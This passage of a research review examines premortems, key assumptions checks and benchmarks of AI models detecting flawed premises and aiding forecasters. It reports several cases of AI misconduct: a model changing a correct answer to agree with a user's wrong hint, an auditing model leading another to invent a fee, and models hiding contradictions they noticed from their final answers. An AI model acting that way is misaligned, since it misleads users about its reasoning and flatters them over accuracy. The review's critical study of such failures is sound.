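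*Premortem light* (2016) reports the test closest to real action. On a challenge course at Michigan Technological University, 48 members of the university's officer training program completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem on half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans on the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans, fixated less on one approach and made fewer errors, and the course did not take longer overall.

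The study's design is strong because it compares each team with itself, which removes differences in ability between teams, and because the researchers observed errors instead of asking people how they felt. But the cadets carried out their own plans minutes after making them, so they could avoid many failures just by having thought of them. An analyst who thinks of a way the truce could collapse can't prevent it, and benefits only by adjusting the forecast by the right amount. The cadets' results therefore support using premortems on plans more than on forecasts.

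Teams on longer projects can also identify a problem and then leave it alone. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in all, through a year of building computer games. In premortems early in the project, teams listed an average of about 18 reasons for failure and 17 remedies. One common worry was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branches, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. The study had no comparison teams, so the premortems may have helped in other ways.

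Organizations that use premortems regularly tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy facilities, reviewed 39 premortems done over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It credited the technique with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. People who choose a technique and keep using it that long are likely to think well of it, so the review is better evidence that users were satisfied than that fewer projects failed.

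The largest comparison, *Problems with Premortems* by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, is less encouraging. It covers three experiments and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or their own fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or guessed how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. The others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise. Participants could also try to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating their prediction.

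The premortem made people less confident, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. But it also made them more likely to blame a bad result on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely than the others to take action.

Gandhi and colleagues consider the blame a self-serving bias. That fits someone who sets a health goal and then imagines that the weather ruined it, but it is less convincing for basketball, because someone predicting a game has no control over the result. Forecasters need to think about causes outside their control, such as the paymaster's budget. The finding is more troubling for planners, who may end up with a list of things they can't fix, though they can still hedge against some of them. Klein could also object that the participants worked alone online, while a premortem is meant to let people say things they would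 otherwise hesitate to say in front of colleagues. The failure to act is harder to dismiss, because the exercise had reduced people's confidence as intended.

### When considering every outcome makes people surer

Researchers have also recommended asking forecasters for a probability for every possible outcome, which is a simpler way to make them consider that they might be wrong. If the analyst's best guess is that the truce will last eight months, the analyst would divide 100% among "under three months", "three to six months", "six to nine months" and so on. In earlier research, people who did this ended up with wider ranges than people who gave a range they were 90% sure of, and the wider ranges contained the right answer more often.

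Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the format might cause this result. People who see eight boxes may put a few percent in each, even those that seem impossible, which widens the range without changing their beliefs. Hu and Simmons therefore had people make a prediction, randomly assigned some of them to fill in the boxes, and then asked everyone the same questions about their confidence.

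The exercise was expected to reduce overconfidence, but in ten experiments it usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. In one, 583 football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions were within 5 points of the result 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance of this at about 61%. The exercise raised that estimate by about 4 percentage points compared with doing nothing.

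In another experiment, 1,816 people estimated what share of respondents would prefer, for example, Thanksgiving to Christmas. People who filled in the boxes were again 4 to 5 points more confident that they were close to the right answer, but no more accurate. It made no difference whether they filled them in before or after making their best guess. Hu and Simmons then tried three changes to the exercise to lower people's confidence, but each either had no effect or backfired. Their last two experiments suggest that dividing up the probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

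In most of the experiments where they could check, Hu and Simmons also reproduced the older result that filling in the boxes gives wider ranges. A researcher who looked only at the ranges would therefore have concluded that the exercise made people more cautious, even though the same people said they were surer and, in one experiment, were somewhat more willing to bet money on their predictions. This is a clear case of false rigor, but the effect was only a few points and the participants were members of the public recruited online, so it may not carry over to analysts.

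Hu and Simmons distinguish this exercise from explicit instructions to consider other possibilities, which reduced overconfidence and sometimes improved accuracy in earlier studies. The difference may be whether people have to think of reasons. Someone can type 10% next to "under three months" without imagining how the truce would collapse, but a premortem requires them to explain how it collapsed. A key assumptions check could lower or raise confidence in a forecast. Analysts who seriously ask when a premise would fail are looking for reasons, but those who just write "supported" next to each premise may become more confident.

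### No direct test of the key assumptions check

Stephen Coulthart's 2015 dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated 12 core techniques using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. It found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In 2023, a German psychologist reviewed the evidence on the same three techniques and found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for ACH.

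People disagree about Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) mostly because most of the experiments that count against it came out after 2015. But in 2015 Coulthart had already found that weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. Heuer's rule for ranking hypotheses depends on looking for evidence against them.

Both reviews support devil's advocacy. This is consistent with Nemeth's experiments, because an advocate can be better than no criticism but worse than a colleague who really disagrees. If nobody in an office disagrees, its only choice is between an advocate and no criticism. The reviews therefore give it some reason to appoint an advocate, though its members may end up surer of their original view.

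Coulthart also found that working face to face makes people less creative, and an experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. These results support Klein's rule that people write down their reasons alone before they share them. They also suggest that some of a premortem's benefit may come from the silent writing, which a group could do without imagining a failure.

Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who had been trained in the techniques or thought them valuable were more likely to use them. Time pressure had no detectable relationship with use, although the analysts RAND interviewed complained about how long the techniques take. If the survey is right, using a language model to run an audit in minutes may not lead many more analysts to do one.

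Coulthart found good evidence for three techniques, but the key assumptions check is not one of them, and the 2023 review did not cover it. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that tests the check on its own by comparing the accuracy of forecasters who list and rate their assumptions with that of forecasters who don't. Yet Artner and colleagues name it as one of the four most common structured techniques in US intelligence. They also note that a check may leave no trace in the finished report, so even a large review of reports might not show which analysts had used one.

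Without a test, the case for the key assumptions check depends on what Heuer and Pherson call face validity. They mean that a technique designed to counter a known mental error has a reasonable claim to be useful if it appears to work. Listing assumptions seems likely to help people who have overlooked one, but asking forecasters to consider every outcome seemed just as sensible before Hu and Simmons's results cast doubt on it.

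## Tests of whether AI models can find hidden assumptions

Researchers have not directly tested the key assumptions check, but they have tested the ability to find a faulty or missing premise in someone's writing, which any AI-run version of the check needs.

Researchers usually take a sound problem, remove one premise or make it false or contradictory, and give the altered problem to a model. They then score whether the model's answer mentions the flaw, locates it and responds sensibly.

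Other tests compare a model's answer with an annotated one. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel et al., 2026) collects several in which a model reads a reason and a conclusion and has to supply the warrant, the unstated premise that connects them. For example, the warrant connecting "the fighters get their wages" to "the truce will hold" is that paid fighters obey orders. In one version the model picks the better of two warrants, which is easier to score but less like an audit, where the model has to come up with the candidates itself.

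### Flaws planted in mathematics problems

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, built a test called PCBench from mathematics problems. In one example, a library has 50 books, half of them in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish. The researchers added a sentence saying that 20% of the books are in German, then asked how many are in Spanish. A model can answer "20" without comment or point out the contradiction.

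Li and colleagues gave each of PCBench's 1,200 flawed problems to 15 models twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Another model graded the answers. Without the instruction, the models reported 4.0% to 40.5% of the flaws, averaging about 26%. With it, they reported 53.5% to 77.9%, averaging about 66%. The gap was widest for OpenAI's o4-mini, which went from 4.0% to 74.2%.

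An analyst who asks a model only for the chance that the ceasefire holds is therefore likely to get an answer that accepts the question's premises. Asking for a key assumptions check should work much better, though on these problems models missed a third of the flaws even when they were looking for them.

The models were best at noticing direct contradictions like the one about the library. They did worst when the researchers gave them a half-finished solution containing a mistake and asked them to complete it. This suggests that a model asked to finish an analyst's draft report may not question the first half.

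Some models recognized a flaw in a question but didn't mention it in their answer. In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, and Mariah is said to use both a quarter of a skein and 182 yards, which is half a skein. DeepSeek-R1 considered the contradiction repeatedly in its reasoning and decided to ignore the quarter. Its final answer didn't mention the contradiction, so it contained a new assumption hidden from the user.

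### The cost of telling a model to look

Every problem that Li and colleagues paired with the instruction to check premises was flawed. A model could therefore score well by objecting to every premise, and their results can't show how often a model given that instruction would object to a sound one.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether models challenge false premises, using real questions from Reddit users. A small model told to check premises challenged 57% of the questions that had no false premise. About a quarter of the questions in the source collection have a false premise. At that rate, even if the model caught every false premise, only 37% of its challenges would be justified, and an analyst would have to sort those from the rest.

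A simple classifier trained on a model's internal states was better at telling false premises from sound ones than the model was when Wagner asked it directly. Using the classifier to decide when to challenge a question tripled the share of challenges that were justified. However, this method requires access to the model's internal states, which commercial chatbots don't give their users. Wagner's models were also small, and larger ones may be more selective about which questions they challenge.

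### Have newer models closed the gap?

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2026, on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of products such as books, films and sports equipment. The models saw some data about the user and the products but were not told to look for flaws. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each detected 58% to 60% of the flaws, while two Llama models from 2024 detected 19% and 23%. On 400 sound requests, the models raised false alarms 0.55% of the time.

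These figures are much higher than the 26% average on PCBench, but they can't show how much the gap has narrowed, because the tasks are different and the main RPCBench results cover only the condition in which the model isn't told to look.

BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense, allows a better comparison over time. According to Arena, a site that evaluates AI models, the share of these questions that OpenAI's models clearly rejected rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's share rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three judges. Models have therefore become better at spotting flaws unprompted, but unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better than GPT-5.4 on nonsense questions but slightly worse than GPT-5.5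 on recommendations, so a good score on one kind of flaw doesn't reliably predict a good score on another.

The kind of flaw matters most in RPCBench, where the averages for all 11 models differ enormously:

| Flaw in the request | Example | Detected unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on information the data doesn't contain | A book with a font larger than 12 points, when the data has no font sizes | 77% |
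| Asks for something the system can't or shouldn't do | An action outside the system, or advice that breaks a safety rule | 67% |
| Contradicts itself or the data | A shop that is open at a time when the data shows it closed | 63% |
| Leaves out something that decides the answer | A weight bench that "can support my weight", with no weight given | 10% |

A missing premise is the closest of the four to a hidden assumption. The person asking for a weight bench hasn't said anything false, but the model has to notice that the answer depends on a detail they left out. The models often treated such requests as complete and didn't ask for the missing detail.

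Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning of some of the models they tested. Their figures imply that when information was missing, these models mentioned it in their reasoning about 41% of the time, but then left it out of the final answer in 73% of those cases. For all kinds of flaw together, the final answer left out 27% of the flaws that the reasoning had found. Models can therefore probably find many more hidden assumptions than they report unprompted, and explicitly asking for missing premises should recover some of the unreported ones.

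Longer reasoning does not reliably improve detection. Chen and colleagues found that detection improved as reasoning grew to a moderate length, then fell sharply for the longest tenth of reasoning texts. Arena also reports that extra reasoning often made models worse at rejecting nonsense, perhaps because training teaches them to solve whatever problem they receive.

When Chen and colleagues removed irrelevant data from 400 requests but kept what was needed to see the flaw, the combined score for detecting, locating and handling the flaw rose from 0.53 to 0.67. An analyst might get a better audit by giving the model the argument and its main evidence instead of the whole file.

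Models also have trouble with charts. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested 14 models on flawed questions that combine text and images. The models rarely challenged the flaws unprompted, particularly when the problem in the image was subtle.

### Assumptions that nobody planted

*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) comes closer to an assumption audit. It covers software requirements, the sentences that tell programmers what a system must do. It defines a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything unstated that a competent software architect would have to take as true to build it correctly. For example, "Doctors can update patient records quickly" doesn't state how quickly, or how many doctors will use the system at once.

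Their system first picks out words that seem vague, then asks a language model what assumption lies behind each one and what could go wrong if it is false. It also drafts a question for the analyst reviewing the requirements, who makes the final decision. In the test, 81% of the assumptions the system listed matched one in the answer key (its precision), and it found 78% of the assumptions in the key (its recall). The same kind of language model, given only a plain request, had a precision of 63% and a recall of 61%. Most of the improvement came from showing the model worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, a technique an analyst could easily copy.

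Weaknesses in the answer key make these figures less reliable. Singh and colleagues refer to manual annotation, but they describe using a language model to write the assumptions. If so, the scores partly measure whether two models produce similar assumptions. The process also discarded any requirement in which the model found no assumptions, so the test can't show whether the system invents assumptions where none matter. A listed assumption counted as correct only if its wording overlapped enough with an entry in the key, so a correct answer in different words could be rejected.

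The examples also show how hard it is to define a correct answer. For a requirement that doctors can update records "quickly", one example gives the hidden assumption as under half a second and another as under two seconds. Both are plausible guesses, and only the author can say what was meant. The useful finding is that the requirement needs a number, and the system's question to the analyst shows this more clearly than its guess does.

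Starting from vague words may also work better for requirements than for forecasts. Given "80% that the ceasefire holds for six months", a system like this might well question the word "holds", but no word in the forecast would lead it to an assumption about the fighters' wages.

### Good alternatives and blurred assumptions

John Borek and Seth Marcotte tested Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on intelligence writing. They rated the output on ODNI's scale for analytic standards and compared it with the work of human analysts. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) reports that the models scored highest on analysis of alternatives, relevance and clear argument. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and tell facts, assumptions and judgments apart. The university's summary gives no scores, so the size of the difference is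 unclear.

This combination can easily produce false rigor. Suppose a model writes a report that gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of holding and discusses two alternatives, secret rearmament and a loss of control over the units. The report is well argued and explains what each outcome would mean for the minister. But its second paragraph states that "the fighters are paid from abroad" as if a source had confirmed this for the coming year, and the main forecast and both alternatives depend on that claim. A reader who sees the two alternatives will reasonably think that someone has tested the forecast, and will have little reason to question a sentence that looks like a fact.

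Scoring each standard separately hides the problem, because the ceasefire report gets full credit for its alternatives and loses a little for its labels. McMahon (2024) argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that an AI tool's alternatives should also have to meet the standard on separating facts, assumptions and judgments. By that rule, the report's alternatives would fail too.

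McMahon, an intelligence analyst for the US government, also suggests what a tool should do. If a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should give those facts and cite a source before it calls the driving evasive. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should change its conclusions. An analyst could check any AI-written report in a similar way, by telling the model that one of its listed assumptions is false and asking for the forecast again. If the forecast stays the same, either the assumption didn't matter or the model didn't base its forecast on the list.

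### Checking numerical forecasts

Many forecasts are lines on a chart, and a model can check far more of them than an analyst could. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Amazon researchers, showed models charts of past data with a forecast attached and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. The researchers planted errors in half of the forecasts by shifting the line, changing its trend, stretching or squeezing its cycles, or adding spikes. On a mixture of these errors, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.88 (a measure combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), compared with 0.97 for one human expert.

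The researchers then told the models when sales promotions would take place. The models did worst when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no rise for the next one. As in RPCBench, the models were worse at noticing that something was missing than that something was wrong.

The study's most informative test compared the models' verdicts on 1,000 real sales forecasts with what happened. At first, the models called the vast majority of the forecasts unreasonable, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. Even then, the share they flagged ranged from 2% for Llama 4 Maverick to nearly 40% for Claude 4.0 Opus.

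The forecasts that the models flagged had a median error 17% to 74% higher than the others, depending on the model. This doesn't prove that the flagged forecasts were badly made, because sales of some products are erratic and any forecast of them will have large errors. In one example, the model flagged a forecast for failing to capture the volatility of past sales. To find out whether the flags are useful, researchers would need to have someone revise the flagged forecasts and see whether the errors shrink.

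### An auditor that agrees with the user

An auditor also has to resist pressure from the person who asked for the audit. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave models 500 mathematics problems, each with a confident but wrong hint from the user. The hints lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the model. In one case, Llama 3.3 correctly calculated a total of 45, then wrote, "To align with your suggestion, the total is 50."

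In another case, the auditing model introduced a false assumption. The problem asked by how much the fees on a house sale exceeded a budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered $9,500, although the user's hint was $11,403. A second model, acting as a polite auditor, praised the calculation and suggested that the hint might mean they had missed a setup fee. The problem mentioned no such fee, but Claude agreed and added one to make up the difference.

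This is one case, and the models are old, but the same thing could happen with forecasts. An analyst who writes "we are confident in our 80%" and asks a model for the key assumptions may get a list of reasons that make 80% look right. Those reasons would be much harder to spot than an invented fee because they can't be checked against a known answer.

A firm auditor, which pointed out contradictions and told the model to ignore hints, did better on the mathematics problems and raised every model's accuracy. It was less reliable on questions about cause and effect, which are closer to forecasting. Under the strictest version of the audit, GPT-4o's auditor caught 83% of the model's errors, but accuracy fell by about two points because the model also abandoned many correct answers when criticized. Every model tested left about half of its detected errors uncorrected.

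Chang and Geng kept the correct answers from the auditor so it could judge only whether the steps supported the conclusion. Forecasters can do the same by giving the model the evidence and the argument, but not the forecast or the manager's opinion. They can also run the audit twice, once with a stated forecast of 80% and once with 40%. If the two lists of assumptions lean in different directions, the stated forecast is influencing the model.

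Chang and Geng also found that the choice of AI judge affects the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to abandon 17% of its correct answers under criticism when GPT-4o judged the answers, and 33% when the newer GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. Small differences between models mean little, because most of the tests in this section rely on AI judges. Chen and colleagues compared their AI judging with human judgments on 500 answers and found 95% agreement on whether a model had detected the flaw, but only 71% on how well it had handled it.

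### Scoring the list against what happened

All the tests with planted flaws have an answer key, because the researchers inserted the flaw and made sure that it mattered, but a real forecast has none. If a model lists ten assumptions behind the ceasefire forecast, a judge can score the list on whether each assumption is plausible and whether the forecast depends on it at all. Under that scoring, a list that omits the wages but includes the president staying in office, which hardly affects the forecast, could do as well as a list that includes the wages and omits the president.

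A better test would use human forecasts with written reasons, on questions that resolved after the models were trained. A model would read each forecast and list a few of its assumptions, worded so that researchers can check whether they came true. For each assumption, the model would estimate the probability that it holds, and the probability of the forecast event if it holds and if it fails. The law of total probability then gives a revised forecast. Researchers could compare the Brier scores of the original and revised forecasts, and check whether the assumptions the model called doubtful failed more often than the rest.

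Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. In one, people would run the check on the same forecasts. In the other, the model would list assumptions for the question without seeing the analyst's reasons. If those lists improve the forecasts just as much, the model is making its own forecast rather than finding assumptions hidden in the analyst's thinking.

CruxBench and a study by Bhan and colleagues each test part of a model's ability to find hidden assumptions. CruxBench scores a model's sub-questions by how far their answers move market prices, and Bhan and colleagues checked models' warnings against later sales. Neither tests whether the model found an assumption that a particular forecaster had missed.

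The test would need many questions. Suppose every forecast contained a hidden assumption as important as the wages, and the model corrected each one perfectly, from 80% to 62%. The expected gain in Brier score would be 0.032 per question, but luck makes the gain on any one question vary by about five times as much. Researchers would need about 230 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. If only one forecast in four contained such an assumption and the model left the others alone, they would need about 940. A model can audit a thousand forecasts in an afternoon, but human teams could hardly audit that many, so the comparison with people would have to be smaller and less certain.

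The test also can't score an assumption that no event can confirm or refute. If the analyst and the minister mean different things by "holds", a model that points this out may have found the most important assumption in the report without changing the Brier score.

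## Experiments in which AI helps individual forecasters

When a forecaster asks a model for help, the model can list the forecast's assumptions, but it will also supply facts, criticism and a probability, any of which could change the forecast. Most experiments on AI assistance provide all of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much an audit of assumptions alone would help.

### One good assistant and one bad one

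Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people recruited online to predict six numbers for the end of the following month. The numbers included the dollar's price in rubles, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights operating worldwide on December 31. Everyone had to send at least one message to a chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to behave like a superforecaster by starting from base rates, weighing the arguments on both sides and giving a range. A second group had the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group had a much weaker model that was instructed not to forecast.

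The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth and divided by the spread of the control group's errors, so that errors in rubles and in flights could be compared. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 among users of the good assistant (24% lower), and 0.64 among users of the bad one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance.

The bad assistant's success is odd, because its own forecasts were poor. When the researchers put the questions directly to both assistants, the bad one was less accurate on all six. It put the number of migrants at nearly six times the true figure, while the good assistant's estimate was 20% too high.

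Much of the explanation lies in one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many people seem to have guessed Bitcoin's price in dollars instead, which was far too low. Users of the bad assistant were at most half as likely as the others to give an answer that could have been a price. Their median answer was about 100,000 times higher than the others' and much closer to the truth. People who confused the two had a hidden assumption about what the question meant, and seeing a number of roughly the right size may have been enough to correct it without anyone pointing out the mistake.

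Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. But Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question only after seeing the results, so their ranking of the two assistants should be tested again in a new experiment.

Each group's medians also give an estimate of its collective accuracy. Without the hash-rate question, the error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad assistant helped the average person but nearly doubled the group's error. It probably improved the forecasts of people who would have been far off and pulled more sensible people toward its own mistakes. The diversity prediction theorem describes this gap between individual and group accuracy. With the hash-rate question included, the group with the bad assistant was the most accurate, so the result depends heavily on one of the six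 questions.

### Better reasoning or a copied number?

The two assistants ran on a stronger model than the control group's chatbot and, unlike it, gave numbers and discussed the future. Users could have improved by thinking harder after a good conversation or by copying the assistant's number. Schoenegger and colleagues favor the conversation as an explanation because the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one.

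The results for single questions are mixed on whether users copied the assistant. On the ruble question, the bad assistant's answer was 70% too high, and its users did slightly worse than the control group, as we would expect if they had copied it. On the number of flights, its answer was 46% too high, but its users had the smallest errors of the three groups.

Most people also have no idea how many flights operate in a day. MacGregor and Armstrong found that direct guesses at such unfamiliar quantities can be off by a factor of almost 100, so nearly any informed number helps. An analyst who has followed a ceasefire for a year has much less to gain from one. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so the weak chatbot could have made the control group's forecasts worse, although the researchers think this unlikely.

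### Adopting, checking and working back and forth

A pilot study in Berkeley looked at how people used the AI. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 people into 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had one of four models, ranging from a small open model to Gemini 3 Pro. Team members worked together, but each entered their own probabilities for ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it. The Brier scores (lower is better) were:

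| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Worked back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's prices | | 0.035 |

The people who used the model to check a prior guess did worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. This result should worry anyone planning an AI-run audit, because an analyst who writes down 80% and then asks a model to examine it is doing much the same thing. Ming reports that these people used the model to reinforce their own reasoning instead of challenging it, as one would expect if the model was agreeing with them.

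The nine people who worked back and forth with the model asked what could intervene and what the market might be missing, while the model supplied the data. This reverses the roles in an AI-run audit, because the humans were looking for the hidden assumptions. Ming says that this group matched or exceeded the market, but its score of 0.038 is slightly worse than the market's 0.035.

All of these findings depend on grouping people after the fact. The nine successful participants also scored much higher on intellectual humility and curiosity, so they might have done well with any method. Teammates shared a conversation, so the nine may be only three or four independent cases. Ming also excluded one participant whose Brier score was −0.005, which is impossible for an average of squares and suggests an error in the data.

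A safer comparison pools everyone who had AI, whatever they did with it. Weighted by size, the three groups average 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 of people without AI and far worse than the models alone. Even the people who adopted the model's answer did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071. They must have changed some of the answers, and on balance their changes made the forecasts worse.

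### How well AI forecasts by itself

In 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Early in the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected that AI would catch up in November. By July, earlier than projected, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

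ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are about standard data series such as share prices, where the institute thinks AI has an advantage because the work is largely looking up data and base rates. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these too, the first time an AI had done so.

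Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. The institute has to bridge two years with a statistical adjustment, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

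Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were given, after correcting for the number tested. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close. The objection is fair, but it applies to the humans as well. Forecasters can use the price when a question has a liquid market, so AI forecasts matter more for questions without one.

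A second series of contests avoids the problem of the old human baseline. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has a team of professional forecasters compete with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last margin is far too small to distinguish from chance. The top four places on the individual leaderboard still went to people.

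The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while a bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup, he says they are close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the Metaculus standings are public.

An audit differs slightly from these contests because it needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance that the truce holds if the wages stop. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts these first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. A model with an excellent record on questions like "Will the truce hold?" may therefore be less reliable on the conditional forecasts that an audit needs.

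### Models that make the same mistakes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how much it helps to check one model's forecast against two others. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that they always err together, and all three tended to overestimate the probability of events.

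With that correlation, Page's formula for group error implies that averaging the three models removes only about 15% of the error variance. This is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent models, and averaging an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to averaging only 1.3.

Part of the 0.77 correlation is unavoidable. If two analysts independently give the truce a 70% and an 80% chance of holding and it collapses, both forecasts will be too high, so their errors correlate. Spiro quotes correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds but did not measure them on the same questions, so the difference between models and people is less certain than it looks. The models are also two generations old.

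Spiro then asked whether such errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast before the launch with its forecast early in 2023. The community had moved toward the models' predictions, but it had also moved toward the truth. After allowing for that, he found no detectable influence from the models.

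This is weak reassurance. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. It ended about three months after the launch, when few people could have relied on a chatbot for forecasts, and it used predictions from models that did not exist at the time. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. On the full set of questions, the community's Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

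Before ChatGPT's release, the community's errors across five topics already followed the models' pattern, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training data. Five topics are very few, and the pattern reversed after the release, possibly by chance. But if he is right, a model used as an auditor will tend to overlook the same assumptions that people generally overlook.

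Different models can slightly improve each other's forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had the same information, their log loss fell about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve, and may have become slightly worse.

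The gain is small. It was the only statistically significant result among four comparisons, and it would not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Still, an analyst who has drafted a forecast with one model loses nothing by having a different model audit it.

### Hearing both sides

An analyst can have models argue with each other instead of asking each for its opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people pairs of claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with one true claim in each pair. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three short rounds.

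People chose the right claim 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% after. Another group's accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after they consulted a single AI adviser that argued for one claim and answered questions. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance because, judging from the percentages, each group had only 80 to 90 people.

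This result makes sense because the adviser argued for the false claim as often as the true one, while in a debate someone always argued for the truth. An AI devil's advocate is like the adviser, since it argues against the forecast whether or not the forecast is sound. An analyst can turn the exercise into a debate by also asking for the strongest case that the truce will survive a missed payday.

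Debate did less for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma's fell from 72% to 48%. It therefore seems unwise to have a weak model decide which side of an audit has won. Discussion among seven judges improved their accuracy when they were a mixture of models but not when they were all copies of one model, in line with Schneider and Schramm's result.

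All these questions had known answers. In a debate about the truce, neither side can yet be shown to be right, so the analyst has to turn two good arguments into a probability. No experiment has shown that debate helps analysts do this.

### When to audit and when to average

If a model forecasts as well as an expert, the analyst can average its forecast with their own, which takes much less work than an audit. Suppose the analyst gives 80%, the model gives 60% because it started from the base rate, and the true chance is 62%. The average is 70%. The analyst's expected Brier score is 0.032 worse than the best possible, while the average's is only 0.006 worse. Averaging removes four-fifths of the avoidable error without anyone examining the analyst's assumptions.

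Averaging two forecasters can be less accurate than using the better one alone. If their errors are independent and unbiased, averaging is more accurate as long as the worse forecaster's squared error is less than three times the better one's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the limit drops to about 1.3 times. In Ming's study, people without AI had 2.7 times the error of the models, so averaging would probably have been worse than using the models' forecasts alone.

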